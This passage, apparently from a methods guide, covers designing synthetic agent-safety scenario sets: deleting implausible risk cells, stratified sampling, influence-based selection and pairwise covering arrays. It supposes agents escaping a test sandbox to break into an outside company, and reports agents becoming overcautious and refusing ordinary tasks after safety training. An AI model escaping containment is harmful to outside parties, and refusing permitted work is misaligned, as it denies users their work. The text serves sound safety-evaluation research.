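Only about 2% of the surviving cells are incoherent, but about 102 of the 502 deleted cells, or one in five, were good. Someone who checks only the surviving cells would miss these wrongly deleted ones.

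The error rates are illustrative, and a real judge may do worse. In Risky-Bench, people corrected fewer than 5% of a judge model's verdicts, but that judge had an easier task. It received the full record of a run and a written safety rule, and had to decide whether the agent had broken the rule. A judge of cells gets only four labels and has to decide whether any scenario could fit them.

A judge's mistakes are also harder to repair than a rule's. A wrong rule may delete 165 cells at once, but it's one line in a record, and the developer can restore all the cells by removing that line. A judge's 102 wrong deletions are scattered across the grid, possibly with 102 different explanations.

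### Why rare cells are at greater risk

The calculation assumes that every coherent cell has the same 5% risk of being removed by mistake, which would eliminate about seven of the 145 remaining worst cells. The actual loss is probably larger, because people and language models tend to find a situation plausible when it resembles others they know, and many of the worst cells describe things that have rarely or never happened.

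In PropensityBench, reviewers judge whether a workplace makes sense within its risk domain. According to their guidance, a news outlet suits cybersecurity but not biosecurity, because biological threats are "less likely to occur" there. That reason concerns frequency, and the setting is still possible. The benchmark's own list of biosecurity dangers includes giving the public access to high-risk knowledge, which an agent at a newspaper would do by publishing a confidential laboratory file.

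To keep the benchmark realistic, Sehwag and colleagues also left out the highest level of each kind of pressure on the agent. The levels run from 0 to 10, and level 10 stands for catastrophic situations. For time pressure, however, level 10 means that the deadline has already passed, which happens in offices every day, so removing a whole level because most of it seems too extreme can also remove ordinary cases.

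Nakagawa and Tsuchiya proposed counting web search results for pairs of software settings and excluding the pairs with extremely few. Wu and colleagues' survey, which describes the method, mentions only preliminary experiments. In a risk grid, this method would delete combinations that few people had written about, so the dangers it would be most likely to delete by mistake are new ones.

These examples show that designers use frequency to decide what to include, but they don't measure how frequency affects judges. In CircuitSynth's results, an ordinary language model seldom produced rare combinations. Such a model may also be quicker to reject them, though this doesn't necessarily follow. A proper test would compare how often a judge rejects common and rare cells that are all known to be coherent.

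If the judge is more likely to wrongly reject rare cells, its overall error rate can hide the problem. For example, if it wrongly rejects 25% of the 145 worst cells and 3.5% of the other 1,885 coherent cells, it still deletes about 102 coherent cells, or 5%. But about 36 of those are worst cells, compared with about seven if the error rate were 5% for every cell. A developer who tests the judge on a random sample of the grid would see almost no difference.

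### A hypothetical break-in as a test

Suppose agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escape the test environment and break into an outside company's systems, although no user asked them to.

A developer might describe this case as "no malicious user, agent's own failure, severe harm to an outside company". In the worked grid, it belongs under "inherent failure of the model", "security and system integrity" and "severe". Its place among the three reversibility levels depends on how much of the damage the company can repair.

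The rules in the worked example would keep all three cells. None of the 20 forbidden pairs includes an inherent failure of the model, and the ban on "catastrophic and reversible" doesn't apply to severe harm. Judging the levels in pairs would also keep them, since a faulty agent can damage a computer system.

A judge that checks for realism might decide differently. PropensityBench's judge must reject actions that couldn't occur given the agent's role and workplace. The agent's role here is to take a test, which doesn't involve attacking an outside company, so the judge might well reject the scenario as far-fetched.

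A rule about the environment could be just as harmful. Someone might write that agents under evaluation can't affect outside companies because the evaluation keeps them contained. Although it sounds like a fact about the environment, this rule describes how a safety measure is meant to work, and many of the most dangerous scenarios begin when such a measure fails. A developer should accept "the agent has no payment tool" as a reason to delete a combination, but not "the agent isn't allowed to make payments" or "the sandbox would stop it".

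An invented case can't show how often filters make this mistake, and the answers above are guesses about what each filter would do. Developers could run a fairer test by describing many documented incidents using the grid's levels and mixing these cells with the others. If the filter rejects any of the documented cells as impossible, that is a proven mistake, because the incident happened.

### Safeguards against wrong deletions

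The most important safeguard is to delete a cell only if the person or model rejecting it can identify which levels clash and the definition or missing tool that makes them clash. Calling a cell "unrealistic", "unlikely" or "too extreme" isn't enough. This rule will leave more incoherent cells in the grid, but that is usually better than losing good ones. With a judge that wrongly rejects 1% of good cells and keeps 30% of bad ones, the worked grid would lose about 20 good cells instead of 102 and keep about 134 bad ones instead of 45. Checks on the finished scenarios can still catch many of the remaining bad cells.

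Cells that are unusual but possible can stay at a lower weight. Software testers call a combination they would prefer to avoid a soft constraint, whereas no test may break a hard constraint. If 300 of the 2,030 remaining cells look odd and the developer gives them a quarter of the normal weight, they still receive about 42 of 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, compared with about 148 at full weight. The most dangerous cells should keep their full weight however odd they look.

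Wu and colleagues describe a method by Bryce and Colbourn that gives undesirable combinations negative weights, so that they appear only in the last tests on the list. If a developer runs out of money and cuts the list short, these combinations are never tested, a problem that random drawing avoids.

A second reviewer should check the worst cells before anyone deletes them. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of coherent cells, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly reject only 0.25%. Among the 145 worst cells, the expected number wrongly deleted falls from about seven to less than one. However, two language models may well make the same mistakes. When Zheng and colleagues compared two judge models from different companies on finished runs, the models disagreed in only 3.4% of cases. Such agreement is reassuring if both models are right, but it also means that a second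 model may seldom correct the first. A specialist in the type of harm would be a better second reviewer, and the developer could ask them to write a scenario that fits the cell instead of judging whether the cell seems plausible.

The developer can run the same exercise on cells that have already been deleted, by taking a random sample, trying to write a scenario for each cell, and having a person check whether the result fits all four levels. With the judge described earlier, a sample of 60 deleted cells would contain about 12 good ones, so the problem would probably show up quickly. If none of the 60 yields a coherent scenario, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the deleted cells were good, as long as the writers would have recognised a good cell.

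Testing each deletion rule makes more sense than sampling from all the deleted cells, because a single coherent scenario disproves a rule. The 20 worst cells that the source-harm rules removed are few enough to test one by one. If someone finds a way for a compromised plugin in the coding workspace to injure a person, the developer should restore 14 of the 15 cells for that pair and then check the other pairs that were excluded for the same reason. The remaining cell stays forbidden because it combines catastrophic and reversible harm.

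## Sampling the grid at random and by strata

The rules of the worked example leave 2,030 of the 2,475 cells, including 145 of the worst cells. A developer who can produce only 1,000 scenarios still has to choose among them, and the simplest way is to draw cells at random.

### Drawing each axis independently

*AgentDoG* describes the usual procedure. For each trajectory, a program independently picks one risk source, one failure mode and one harm. As in ATBench, a planner model then turns the combination into a blueprint. The planner first reasons freely about a task in which the risk could arise naturally.

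Independent draws are easy to program and can reach any cell. If all levels of each axis are equally likely, every cell in the full worked grid has a 1 in 2,475 chance of being drawn. About 18% of draws land on a forbidden combination, and the program has to discard these and draw again, which shifts the totals. The rules forbid more "catastrophic" cells than cells at any other severity level, so the "catastrophic" share of accepted draws falls from 20% to about 14%.

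A developer might correct this by adding scenarios until every level of every axis is equally common, but some cells can still hold more scenarios than others. The table sorts 1,980 hypothetical scenarios by severity and reversibility.

| | Reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 165 | 66 | 165 | 396 |
| Minor | 165 | 66 | 165 | 396 |
| Moderate | 165 | 66 | 165 | 396 |
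| Severe | 165 | 66 | 165 | 396 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 396 | 0 | 396 |
| Total | 660 | 660 | 660 | 1,980 |

The same scenarios could also include 132 for each risk source and 180 for each harm type, so all four axes would look perfectly balanced even though no scenario is both catastrophic and irreversible. Independent draws would almost never produce this pattern, since about 141 of 1,980 accepted draws should be both catastrophic and irreversible. But it could easily arise later if a filter rejected those scenarios and someone replaced them with others that restored the totals.

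### How many cells random draws miss

In a grid of N equally likely cells, one draw misses a given cell with probability 1 − 1/N. After n draws, the chance that the cell is still empty is

(1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/N),

which is also the expected share of empty cells in the whole grid. For the 2,475 cells of the worked grid, this gives:

| Draws | Share of cells still empty | Empty cells |
|---|---|---|
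| 1,000 | 67% | about 1,652 |
| 2,475 | 37% | about 910 |
| 5,000 | 13% | about 328 |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | about 44 |

With as many draws as cells, more than a third of the grid stays empty because many draws land on cells that already have a scenario. The last gaps take the longest to fill. When k cells are empty, the next draw fills one of them with probability k/N, so the average wait is N/k draws. The final cell alone takes 2,475 draws on average. Adding up all the waits gives

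N(ln N + 0.577),

or about 20,800 draws for the full grid. For the 2,030 cells that survive the rules, the figure is about 16,600.

A developer can avoid much of this waste by shuffling the list of surviving cells and using the first 1,000, which gives 1,000 different cells instead of about 790. Shuffling still leaves out 1,030 cells, and about 74 of them would be worst cells.

Random draws miss even more when some levels are less likely than others. A developer may choose unequal probabilities on purpose, for example to match how often each level occurs in deployment. Suppose contaminated memory has a probability of 2% on its axis, physical harm 3%, catastrophic severity 5% and irreversible harm 20%. In 1,000 scenarios, these levels would appear about 20, 30, 50 and 200 times, so none of them would seem neglected. But

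0.02 × 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.000006,

so all four levels meet only once in about 167,000 draws.

Independent draws can also get the real proportions wrong, because levels on different axes often occur together. For example, if 5% of incidents are catastrophic, 20% are irreversible, and 80% of the catastrophic ones are irreversible, then 4% of all incidents are both catastrophic and irreversible. Independent draws that match the 5% and 20% totals would put only 1% of samples in those cells.

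### Choosing which lists to combine

A generator can avoid some of these problems by deciding which lists belong together before it draws from them. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, describe Simula, a system for producing synthetic data on specialised topics. A language model proposes how the data should vary and expands each proposed dimension into a tree of categories. The model makes several proposals for every branch, then criticises them in a separate call, adding, merging or removing categories.

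The model then writes sampling strategies, which specify the trees to draw from together and their weights. For example, a strategy for children's content combines simple topics with suitable formats and leaves out mature themes, so the system doesn't request a horror novel for toddlers. In the worked grid, one strategy could combine the coding workspace's four risk sources with the six harms possible there. This would avoid most forbidden draws, but a strategy that wrongly leaves out a list has the same effect as a wrong exclusion rule.

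One of the two coverage measures used by Davidson and colleagues divides the number of combinations used by the number available. With 100 data points and 200 combinations, this ratio can be at most 0.5. The published algorithm draws one combination at a time and has no explicit step to prevent repeats. If all combinations are equally likely and repeats are allowed, 100 draws reach about 79 different combinations, for a ratio of 0.39.

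For the second measure, a model assigns every finished data point to the most relevant category in each tree. The score is the share of categories at each depth that have at least one data point. The full Simula system almost always covered more of a topic than the real data sets did. However, the measure counts categories within each tree, not combinations across trees. For example, the 1,980 scenarios in the table above would score 100% on all four axes.

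The score also cannot reveal a category missing from the tree. Davidson and colleagues compared one of Simula's trees with an expert taxonomy of language model risks and found that the tree matched about 87% of the expert categories. A model from the same family as the generator judged the matches, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

Wide coverage alone didn't always improve training. The researchers trained a small model on up to 512,000 generated examples in each of several fields, including cybersecurity, law and mathematics. Sampling from the full depth of the trees didn't beat a simpler baseline on law exams and did slightly worse on school mathematics as the amount of data grew. Results improved on every data set when the system also wrote varied scenarios for the same combination. None of these tests involved agent safety. Davidson and Harkous (2026) report in *Designing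 synthetic datasets for the real world* that Simula provides most of the synthetic data for Gemini's safety classifiers, but give no measurements for that use.

The mathematics and law results are a reason not to write each of the 1,000 scenarios for a different cell. An agent may learn more from several different scenarios about one dangerous cell than from one scenario about each of several trivial cells.

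### Giving each group of cells its own share

Stratified sampling lets a developer control how many scenarios each part of the grid receives. The developer divides the cells into groups, called strata, and sets how many random draws to make from each.

For example, the 2,030 surviving cells could form three strata: the worst cells, other serious cells (severe harm, or catastrophic harm that is partly reversible) and cells with at most moderate harm. The table compares three ways to divide 1,000 scenarios among the strata.

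| Stratum | Cells | Proportional | Equal | At least 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst cells | 145 | 71 | 333 | 100 |
| Other serious cells | 580 | 286 | 333 | 277 |
| At most moderate harm | 1,305 | 643 | 334 | 623 |

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of scenarios as its share of cells. The worst cells would get about 71 scenarios on average from simple random draws too, but the number would usually fall between 55 and 87, and stratifying removes that variation.

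Equal allocation gives the worst cells more than two scenarios each on average, but only about one scenario for every four cells with at most moderate harm. As a compromise, the developer can set a minimum per stratum, reserving 100 scenarios for the worst cells and dividing the other 900 between the remaining strata in proportion to their size.

A minimum for a stratum doesn't guarantee that any particular cell in it will be sampled. If cells can repeat, 100 draws from the 145 worst cells reach only about 72 of them. The developer should therefore shuffle the cells within each stratum too.

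### The best allocation depends on the question

If the scenarios are for measuring how often an agent fails, statistics provides a formula for dividing them. Suppose 1% of the agent's tasks in deployment are dangerous, and it fails 30% of those. It fails 1% of the other 99%. The overall failure rate is

0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.29%.

Proportional allocation would give the dangerous tasks 10 of 1,000 draws. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, also considers how much the results vary within each stratum. If stratum h makes up a share W_h of all tasks and its results have a standard deviation of σ_h, it receives

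n_h = n × W_h σ_h ÷ Σ W_i σ_i

of the n draws, where the sum runs over all strata. For a failure rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.458 for the dangerous tasks and 0.099 for the ordinary ones. Multiplied by the weights, these become 0.0046 and 0.0985, so the dangerous tasks get about 4.4% of the budget, or 44 draws.

If a failure on a dangerous task does 1,000 times as much damage, the developer may want to estimate the expected damage instead of the failure rate. The standard deviation for the dangerous tasks is then 1,000 times as large, and their share of the budget rises to about 98%. For three questions, the table shows the standard error under each allocation, which is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

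| Draws from dangerous and ordinary tasks | Standard error of the overall failure rate | Standard error of the failure rate on dangerous tasks | Standard error of the expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 990 (proportional) | 0.34 percentage points | 14.5 points | 48% of the true value |
| 44 and 956 (Neyman, for failures) | 0.33 points | 6.9 points | 23% |
| 500 and 500 (equal) | 0.44 points | 2.0 points | 7% |
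| 979 and 21 (Neyman, for damage) | 2.1 points | 1.5 points | 5% |

Increasing the number of dangerous tasks from 10 to 44 barely improves the estimate of the overall failure rate. With 979, that estimate becomes almost useless, because its standard error exceeds the 1.29% rate that the developer wants to measure. Yet 979 is the best choice for estimating the damage, so the right allocation depends on what the developer wants to estimate.

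The formula also requires failure rates, which the developer doesn't know before testing. A small pilot can provide rough estimates, but if the agent fails 5% of the tasks in a stratum, a pilot of 20 tasks has a 36% chance of finding no failures. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign no further draws to that stratum. Setting a minimum number of draws per stratum protects against this.

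Neyman's formula is designed for estimation and can't determine how to divide a training set. An estimate can draw on forty nearly identical scenarios if such scenarios are equally common in deployment, but the fortieth version of one deletion accident probably teaches an agent very little. How much a scenario helps depends on what the agent has already learned and how well it applies the lesson elsewhere, and neither the number of cells nor the failure rate measures that. A developer can use strata to ensure that the training set includes every serious kind of harm, but must still judge how large each share should be.

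### Correcting for over-represented dangers

A set that oversamples dangerous scenarios makes an agent look worse than it would in ordinary use. In the example, an equal split would produce about 150 failures among the 500 dangerous tasks and 5 among the 500 ordinary ones. The raw failure rate would be 15.5%, twelve times the true rate.

The developer can correct this by giving each result a weight equal to the stratum's share in deployment divided by its share in the sample. Each dangerous task then counts 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 times and each ordinary task 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98 times. The weighted rate is

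(150 × 0.02 + 5 × 1.98) ÷ 1,000 = 1.29%.

This correction matters for interpreting published failure rates. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang et al., 2026) uses detailed risk taxonomies to generate questions about medical advice and self-harm. Language models failed on these questions up to five times as often as on questions written by people. The generated questions are useful for finding weaknesses, but the result doesn't mean that users would see five times as many failures.

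Reweighting is only as accurate as the deployment frequencies it uses, and developers rarely know these for the worst cells. If a developer assumes that dangerous tasks make up 1% of deployment when they actually make up 0.1%, the reweighted failure rate overstates their contribution tenfold. Reporting the failure rate for each stratum as well is safer, since that rate doesn't depend on how common the stratum is.

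Applying the same weights during training would defeat the purpose of including extra dangerous scenarios, because the 500 dangerous examples would together count as much as 10. A developer who wants the agent to learn from them has to accept that the training set doesn't resemble deployment.

The agent may then become too cautious and refuse ordinary tasks. To prevent this, *AgentDoG 1.5* mixed its 28,705 safety trajectories with 50,000 ordinary ones. It tested the resulting model on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks that have agents complete tasks with tools, sometimes while under attack. The table shows how many tasks the model completed when not under attack.

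| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| Ordinary trajectories only | 36.1% | 25.0% |
| Ordinary and filtered safety trajectories | 42.5% | 6.1% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 53.0% | 22.8% |

On AgentDyn, adding the safety data reduced the completion rate from 25.0% to 6.1%. On AgentDojo, the same data raised the rate slightly, and the ordinary trajectories had already caused most of the decline. The researchers didn't vary the share of safety data or count needless refusals separately from other failures, so the results don't show that too many dangerous examples caused the drop on AgentDyn.

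*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) measures needless refusals directly. The researchers put examples of refusals in a model's prompt and then gave it ordinary agent tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused none of the tasks without examples and 14.8% with 20 examples. The effect varied widely between models, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate rose only from 0% to 0.8%. Unlike training, examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a trained agent.

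The last row of the AgentDoG 1.5 table suggests a possible remedy. During reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is scored on each attempt, the researchers grouped an ordinary task with an injection attack and a malicious request from a similar setting. The model could then learn to tell them apart instead of refusing all three. A developer could do the same for the worst cells by pairing two irreversible deletions, one the agent should stop and one the owner has properly approved. Completion rates rose after reinforcement learning but stayed well below the original model's, and the experiment didn't test the grouping separately.

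### Whether later selection keeps the balance

Selecting the best examples from a well-balanced pool can produce an unbalanced set. AgentDoG 1.5 first applied what it calls soft balancing. It labelled each example by risk source, failure mode and harm, and monitored the combinations as well as the totals on each axis. It removed some examples from categories that were too common, and kept rare examples if the trajectory clearly supported the labels.

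Removing examples from the most common combinations works better than balancing each axis separately, and it doesn't force every combination to the same size. If one combination has 200 examples and another has two, cutting the first to 40 reduces the imbalance from 100:1 to 20:1 without inventing weak examples for the second. But removing examples can't fill an empty combination, and the researchers don't specify a threshold for when a combination is too common.

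They then reduced the pool for training their guard model to about 1,000 examples by influence score, which estimates how much training on an example would encourage the desired behaviour. They defined that behaviour with a small set of target prompts, each with one response that recognises a risk and one that misses it. For each prompt, they calculated the change to the model's parameters that would favour the first response over the second, then combined these changes into one direction. An example scores highly if training on it would change the parameters in a similar direction.

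The method comes from Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, who don't count all target prompts equally. Each prompt q has the weight

π_q = p(good response) ÷ [p(good response) + p(bad response)],

where p is the probability the model assigns to a response, adjusted for length. If the model already favours the good response at 0.9 on a prompt about a leaked password, and at only 0.1 on one about a rare catastrophe, the password prompt counts nine times as much. Lin and colleagues choose these weights because the model can learn behaviour close to its own more easily from a few examples. For a risk grid, this could be a serious drawback, since the dangers the model understands least would have the least say in the selection.

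Differences in the scale of influence scores between tasks may also upset the balance. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, found that an earlier influence method, LESS, selected too many examples for a general knowledge test because influence scores for that test were generally high. The extra examples didn't improve the result. The model scored 64.7% on the test when LESS selected 10% of the data, compared with 64.9% for a random selection.

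Dai and colleagues correct this in two steps. They first put the scores for all target prompts on the same scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They then choose examples one at a time, each time picking the one that adds most to a neglected target. With 10% of the data, their method averaged 46.0% on seven tests of skills such as coding and mathematics, compared with 44.4% for LESS and 44.9% for random selection. For a risk grid, the method could protect the worst cells only if some target prompts described them.

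A developer can also reward variety. *Data-DPO* (2026), for example, selects examples by combining a model's estimated preference with general quality and each example's contribution to the set's diversity. But examples can differ in wording and topic and still all describe reversible harm, so the developer would still have to check which cells they cover.

It is unclear whether the selection in AgentDoG 1.5 preserves the earlier balance. Its scoring formula does not depend on the risk categories, and the description of this step includes no quota for them. The paper's chart of risk categories covers the 28,705 safety trajectories, which the researchers selected in a different way for training agents. The 4-billion-parameter guard model trained on the small set correctly identified the risk source in 75.2% of unsafe ATBench trajectories and the harm in 62.9%, so the selection kept much of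 what the model needed. The model could still do poorly on rare combinations, which these averages would not show.

A developer can check whether selecting by influence score removes too many examples from a stratum by counting the examples in each stratum before and after selection. If 2% of the pool comes from the worst cells, a random selection of 1,000 would include about 20 such examples, and seldom fewer than 12. If selecting by influence score keeps only three, the developer should rank the examples within each stratum and take the highest-scoring ones from each, instead of ranking the whole pool together.

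## Building a covering array for the risk grid

A covering array is a list of cells chosen so that every pair of levels from different axes appears in at least one cell. For the worked grid, 165 cells are enough to cover all 388 pairs. Random sampling, with or without strata, leaves it to chance which levels occur together. In 165 random draws from the full grid, about 73 of the pairs would never appear, and about 61 of those would pair a risk source with a harm type.

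### Every pair in six rows

A toy grid with two severity levels, two reversibility levels and three risk sources has 12 cells. Six well-chosen cells together include every pair of levels from different axes.

| Row | Severity | Reversibility | Risk source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minor | reversible | user message |
| 2 | minor | irreversible | web page |
| 3 | severe | reversible | plugin |
| 4 | severe | irreversible | user message |
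| 5 | severe | reversible | web page |
| 6 | minor | irreversible | plugin |

A reader can check the list by picking one level from each of any two columns and finding a row that contains both. "Severe" and "web page", for example, appear together in row 5. The grid has 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 16 such pairs, and each row contains three of them.

In general, a covering array can have any number of axes, and the axes can have different numbers of levels. A covering array of strength t is a list of rows, each with one level from every axis, in which every combination of levels from any t axes appears at least once. Strength 1 only requires every level to appear somewhere, which a developer could check with a chart of each axis. If the strength equals the number of axes, the array must contain the full crossing. Software testers mostly use strength 2, called pairwise, because they have found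 that most failures depend on only one or two settings.

### The smallest possible array

Each row has one level per axis, so it contains only one pair from any two axes. The toy grid has 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of severity and source, so including them all takes at least six rows. Colbourn notes that an array of strength t needs at least as many rows as the product of the t largest numbers of levels. The two longest axes in the worked grid have 15 and 11 levels, so a pairwise array (t = 2) needs at least 15 × 11 = 165 rows.

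Some grids need more rows than this product. With ten axes that each have two levels, such as on and off, the product is only 4, but the smallest pairwise array has six rows. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the known formula for this case. With N rows, an array can cover all pairs for at most

C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

on/off axes, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Five rows are enough for four axes and six rows for ten. Six rows are still very few compared with the 1,024 cells of the full crossing.

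### A formula for the worked grid

The worked grid does reach its minimum of 165. Number the 15 risk sources from i = 0 to 14 and the 11 harm types from j = 0 to 10, in the order of the table that introduced them. Number severity from 0 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic) and reversibility from 0 (reversible) to 2 (irreversible). For every pair (i, j), write one row with

severity = (i + j) mod 5 and reversibility = (i + j) mod 3,

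where "mod" gives the remainder after division. A malicious tool has number 8 and physical harm has number 3. Their sum is 11, which leaves remainders of 1 and 2, so the row reads "malicious tool, physical, minor, irreversible". A scenario for it could involve an injury that leaves a small scar.

| Pair of axes | Pairs | Why none is missing | Rows per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and harm | 165 | every pair has its own row | 1 |
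| Source and severity | 75 | for a fixed source, i + j takes 11 consecutive values | 2 or 3 |
| Source and reversibility | 45 | same reason | 3 or 4 |
| Harm and severity | 55 | for a fixed harm, i + j takes 15 consecutive values | 3 |
| Harm and reversibility | 33 | same reason | 5 |
| Severity and reversibility | 15 | 15 consecutive values give every pair of remainders | 11 |

The last line of the table works because 5 and 3 have no common factor greater than 1, so the two remainders together repeat only every 15 numbers. With six severity levels, the formula would fail because the remainder after division by 6 determines the remainder after division by 3, and only six of the 18 pairs of severity and reversibility would appear. A developer who adds a level would need to check the formula again.

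Random sampling is much less efficient, taking about 940 draws on average to cover every pair of source and harm.

Pairwise arrays also grow much more slowly than the full grid. Adding the 21 failure modes as a fifth axis increases the grid to 51,975 cells, but the minimum number of rows in a pairwise array rises only to 21 × 15 = 315. A similar formula reaches this minimum by assigning each pair of failure mode f and source i the harm (f + i) mod 11, severity (f + 2i) mod 5 and reversibility (f + i) mod 3.

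A strength-3 array for the worked grid needs at least 15 × 11 × 5 = 825 rows, one for each combination of source, harm and severity, the three longest axes. These rows are enough if the row for source i, harm j and severity s has reversibility (i + j + s) mod 3. Any other set of three axes consists of reversibility and two of the longer axes. When the levels on those two are fixed, the remaining one of i, j and s still takes at least five consecutive values, so all three levels of reversibility appear. The 825 rows make up a third of the grid, compared with a fifteenth for the pairwise array.

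### How tools build an array without a formula

Most grids have no such formula, and finding the smallest array can take far too long. Testing tools therefore use methods that quickly produce a complete array but don't guarantee the fewest rows.

AETG, the Automatic Efficient Test Generator, adds one complete row at a time. To build a row, it puts the axes in a random order and fills in their levels to include as many missing pairs as it can. It repeats this with other random orders, typically 50 times, and keeps the best row. It continues adding rows until no pair is missing. Because the orders are random, two runs on the same grid can give different lists.

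The in-parameter-order method adds one axis at a time instead. Lei (2005), in *In-Parameter-Order*, traces it on a small grid with the same numbers of levels as the toy grid. With risk labels added, the trace produces the six rows in the first table:

1. The method crosses severity with reversibility, which gives the first two entries of rows 1 to 4.
2. It then adds a source to each of these rows, choosing one that creates the most new pairs. Row 1 gets "user message". In row 2, "user message" would add only one new pair, because "minor" has already met it, so the row gets "web page". Row 3 gets "plugin" and row 4 "user message".
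3. Four pairs are still missing. "Severe" and "web page" need a new row, whose reversibility stays blank at first. The missing pair "reversible" and "web page" then fills the blank and completes row 5. Row 6 supplies "minor" and "irreversible" with "plugin" in the same way.

Adding levels to existing rows is called horizontal growth, and adding new rows is called vertical growth. Lei, Kacker and colleagues extend the method from pairs to any strength t in *IPOG*. IPOG starts with every combination of the first t axes, then extends the list one axis at a time. On the worked grid, starting with sources and harms would give all 165 source-harm pairs. The program would then fill in severity and reversibility, adding rows only if some pairs were still missing.

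The resulting array can be larger than necessary. In one example, Lei and colleagues build a strength-3 array for three on/off axes and one axis with three levels. The first three axes take eight rows, and the fourth adds 36 combinations to cover. The finished array has 14 rows, although 12 are enough. Crossing the three-level axis with two of the on/off axes gives 12 rows, which cover every combination if the remaining on/off axis is set to the sum of the other three, mod 2.

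The order in which vertical growth handles missing combinations also affects the number of rows. Kacker, Kuhn and Lei (2015), in *Improving IPOG's Vertical Growth Based on a Graph Coloring Scheme*, found that replacing an arbitrary order with a planned one reduced the number of rows for many real systems. Other methods start from a complete list of rows and repeatedly change it. According to Lei and colleagues, these methods can produce smaller arrays than AETG or IPOG but usually take longer.

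IPOG is the basis of ACTS, a free tool from the American standards institute NIST. NIST reports that ACTS has more than 4,000 corporate and university users. IPOG always gives the same array for the same input, which helps if a developer has to rebuild a scenario set.

### Why deleting bad rows breaks the guarantee

The array doesn't yet account for the rules in the worked example, which forbid the pair "catastrophic and reversible" and 20 pairs of sources and harms that can't occur in the coding workspace. Of the 165 rows, 30 break at least one rule.

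Deleting those rows and keeping the other 135 can also remove valid pairs, because each row has four axes and so contains six pairs. For example, the row for a malicious tool and financial harm has the sum 8 + 1 = 9, which makes it catastrophic and reversible, the only forbidden pair in the row. Four of the other five pairs appear elsewhere, but no other row combines a malicious tool with financial harm, so deleting this one would remove a very ordinary kind of attack from the list.

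Deleting all 30 rows would lose 15 of the 367 permitted pairs.

| Axes | Permitted pairs lost | Which pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Source and harm | 10 | among them malicious tool with financial harm, and corrupted tool feedback with privacy harm |
| Source and severity | 4 | hidden repository instructions with catastrophic; compromised plugin with severe; exploited platform vulnerability with catastrophic; compromised dependency with negligible |
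| Harm and severity | 1 | fairness with catastrophic |

Wu and colleagues illustrate the masking effect with a pairwise array of nine tests for a word processor. Three of the tests switch on superscript and subscript together, which isn't allowed, and italic text with a red underline appears only in one of these three. A tester who trusts the array will believe that the program handles italic text with a red underline, although no valid test has tried it. The same thing happens to a risk grid if someone builds the array first and filters out the invalid rows afterwards.

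In the worked grid, a developer can repair the array by hand. Ten rows are forbidden only because they combine "catastrophic" with "reversible". Changing "reversible" to "partly reversible" in each row restores the ten lost pairs of source and harm, and the pair of "fairness" and "catastrophic". Four more changes restore the lost pairs of source and severity.

| Source | Harm | Old severity | New severity | Reversibility (unchanged) |
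|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden repository instructions | reputational | minor | catastrophic | irreversible |
| Compromised plugin | privacy | negligible | severe | partly reversible |
| Exploited platform vulnerability | privacy | minor | catastrophic | irreversible |
| Compromised dependency | privacy | moderate | negligible | reversible |

None of these changes removes the last copy of another permitted pair. The repaired array has 145 rows, the minimum possible, because the rules permit 145 pairs of source and harm and each row can hold only one such pair.

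The strength-3 array is easier to repair. Dropping the rows with forbidden pairs of source and harm leaves 145 × 5 = 725 rows. The developer then changes every "catastrophic and reversible" row to "partly reversible", and the array contains every permitted combination of three levels. Again, 725 rows is the minimum.

### Checking rows while building them

A generator can avoid such repairs by checking each row against the rules as it builds the row. If a partial row contains "compromised plugin" and "physical", the generator rejects that combination and tries another harm.

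The program also has to check for exclusions that follow only from several rules together. For example, under the three rules about reputational harm discussed earlier, it could start a row with "reputational" and "catastrophic" and then have no permitted level of reversibility to complete it.

Wu and colleagues describe two common ways to do this. The first is to call a constraint solver each time the program chooses a level, to check that the partial row can still lead to a valid cell. The second is to work out the minimal forbidden combinations, including the implied ones, and compare each partial row with that list. The program can shorten the list as the row fills up. Once a row contains "catastrophic", for example, the ban on "catastrophic and reversible" becomes a ban on "reversible".

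An older approach removes the conflict by changing the grid. A developer could merge severity and reversibility into one axis whose levels are the 14 permitted pairs. A pairwise array for the new grid needs at least 15 × 14 = 210 rows, compared with 145 before, but it would pair every risk source with every permitted combination of severity and reversibility, including "catastrophic and irreversible". Wu and colleagues note that such changes tend to produce larger arrays and work best when the rules are few and simple. For a risk grid, the 65 extra rows may well be worth having.

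Developers should check that a tool can handle constraints before choosing it. Wu and colleagues found that only 32% of the research papers on generating combinatorial tests up to 2018 dealt with constraints.

The way a tool handles constraints greatly affects its speed on large systems. *An Efficient Algorithm for Constraint Handling in Combinatorial Test Generation* (Kacker, 2013) presents IPOG-C, a version of IPOG that respects constraints. Three improvements to its constraint checks made it 10 to 100 times faster on most of the systems tested. *Constraint Handling In Combinatorial Test Generation Using Forbidden Tuples* (Kacker, Kuhn and Lei, 2015) compares ACTS with Microsoft's PICT on 35 systems. ACTS worked out minimal forbidden combinations only when it needed them, while PICT used constraint solving. ACTS was faster, by a factor of up to 100 on some large systems.

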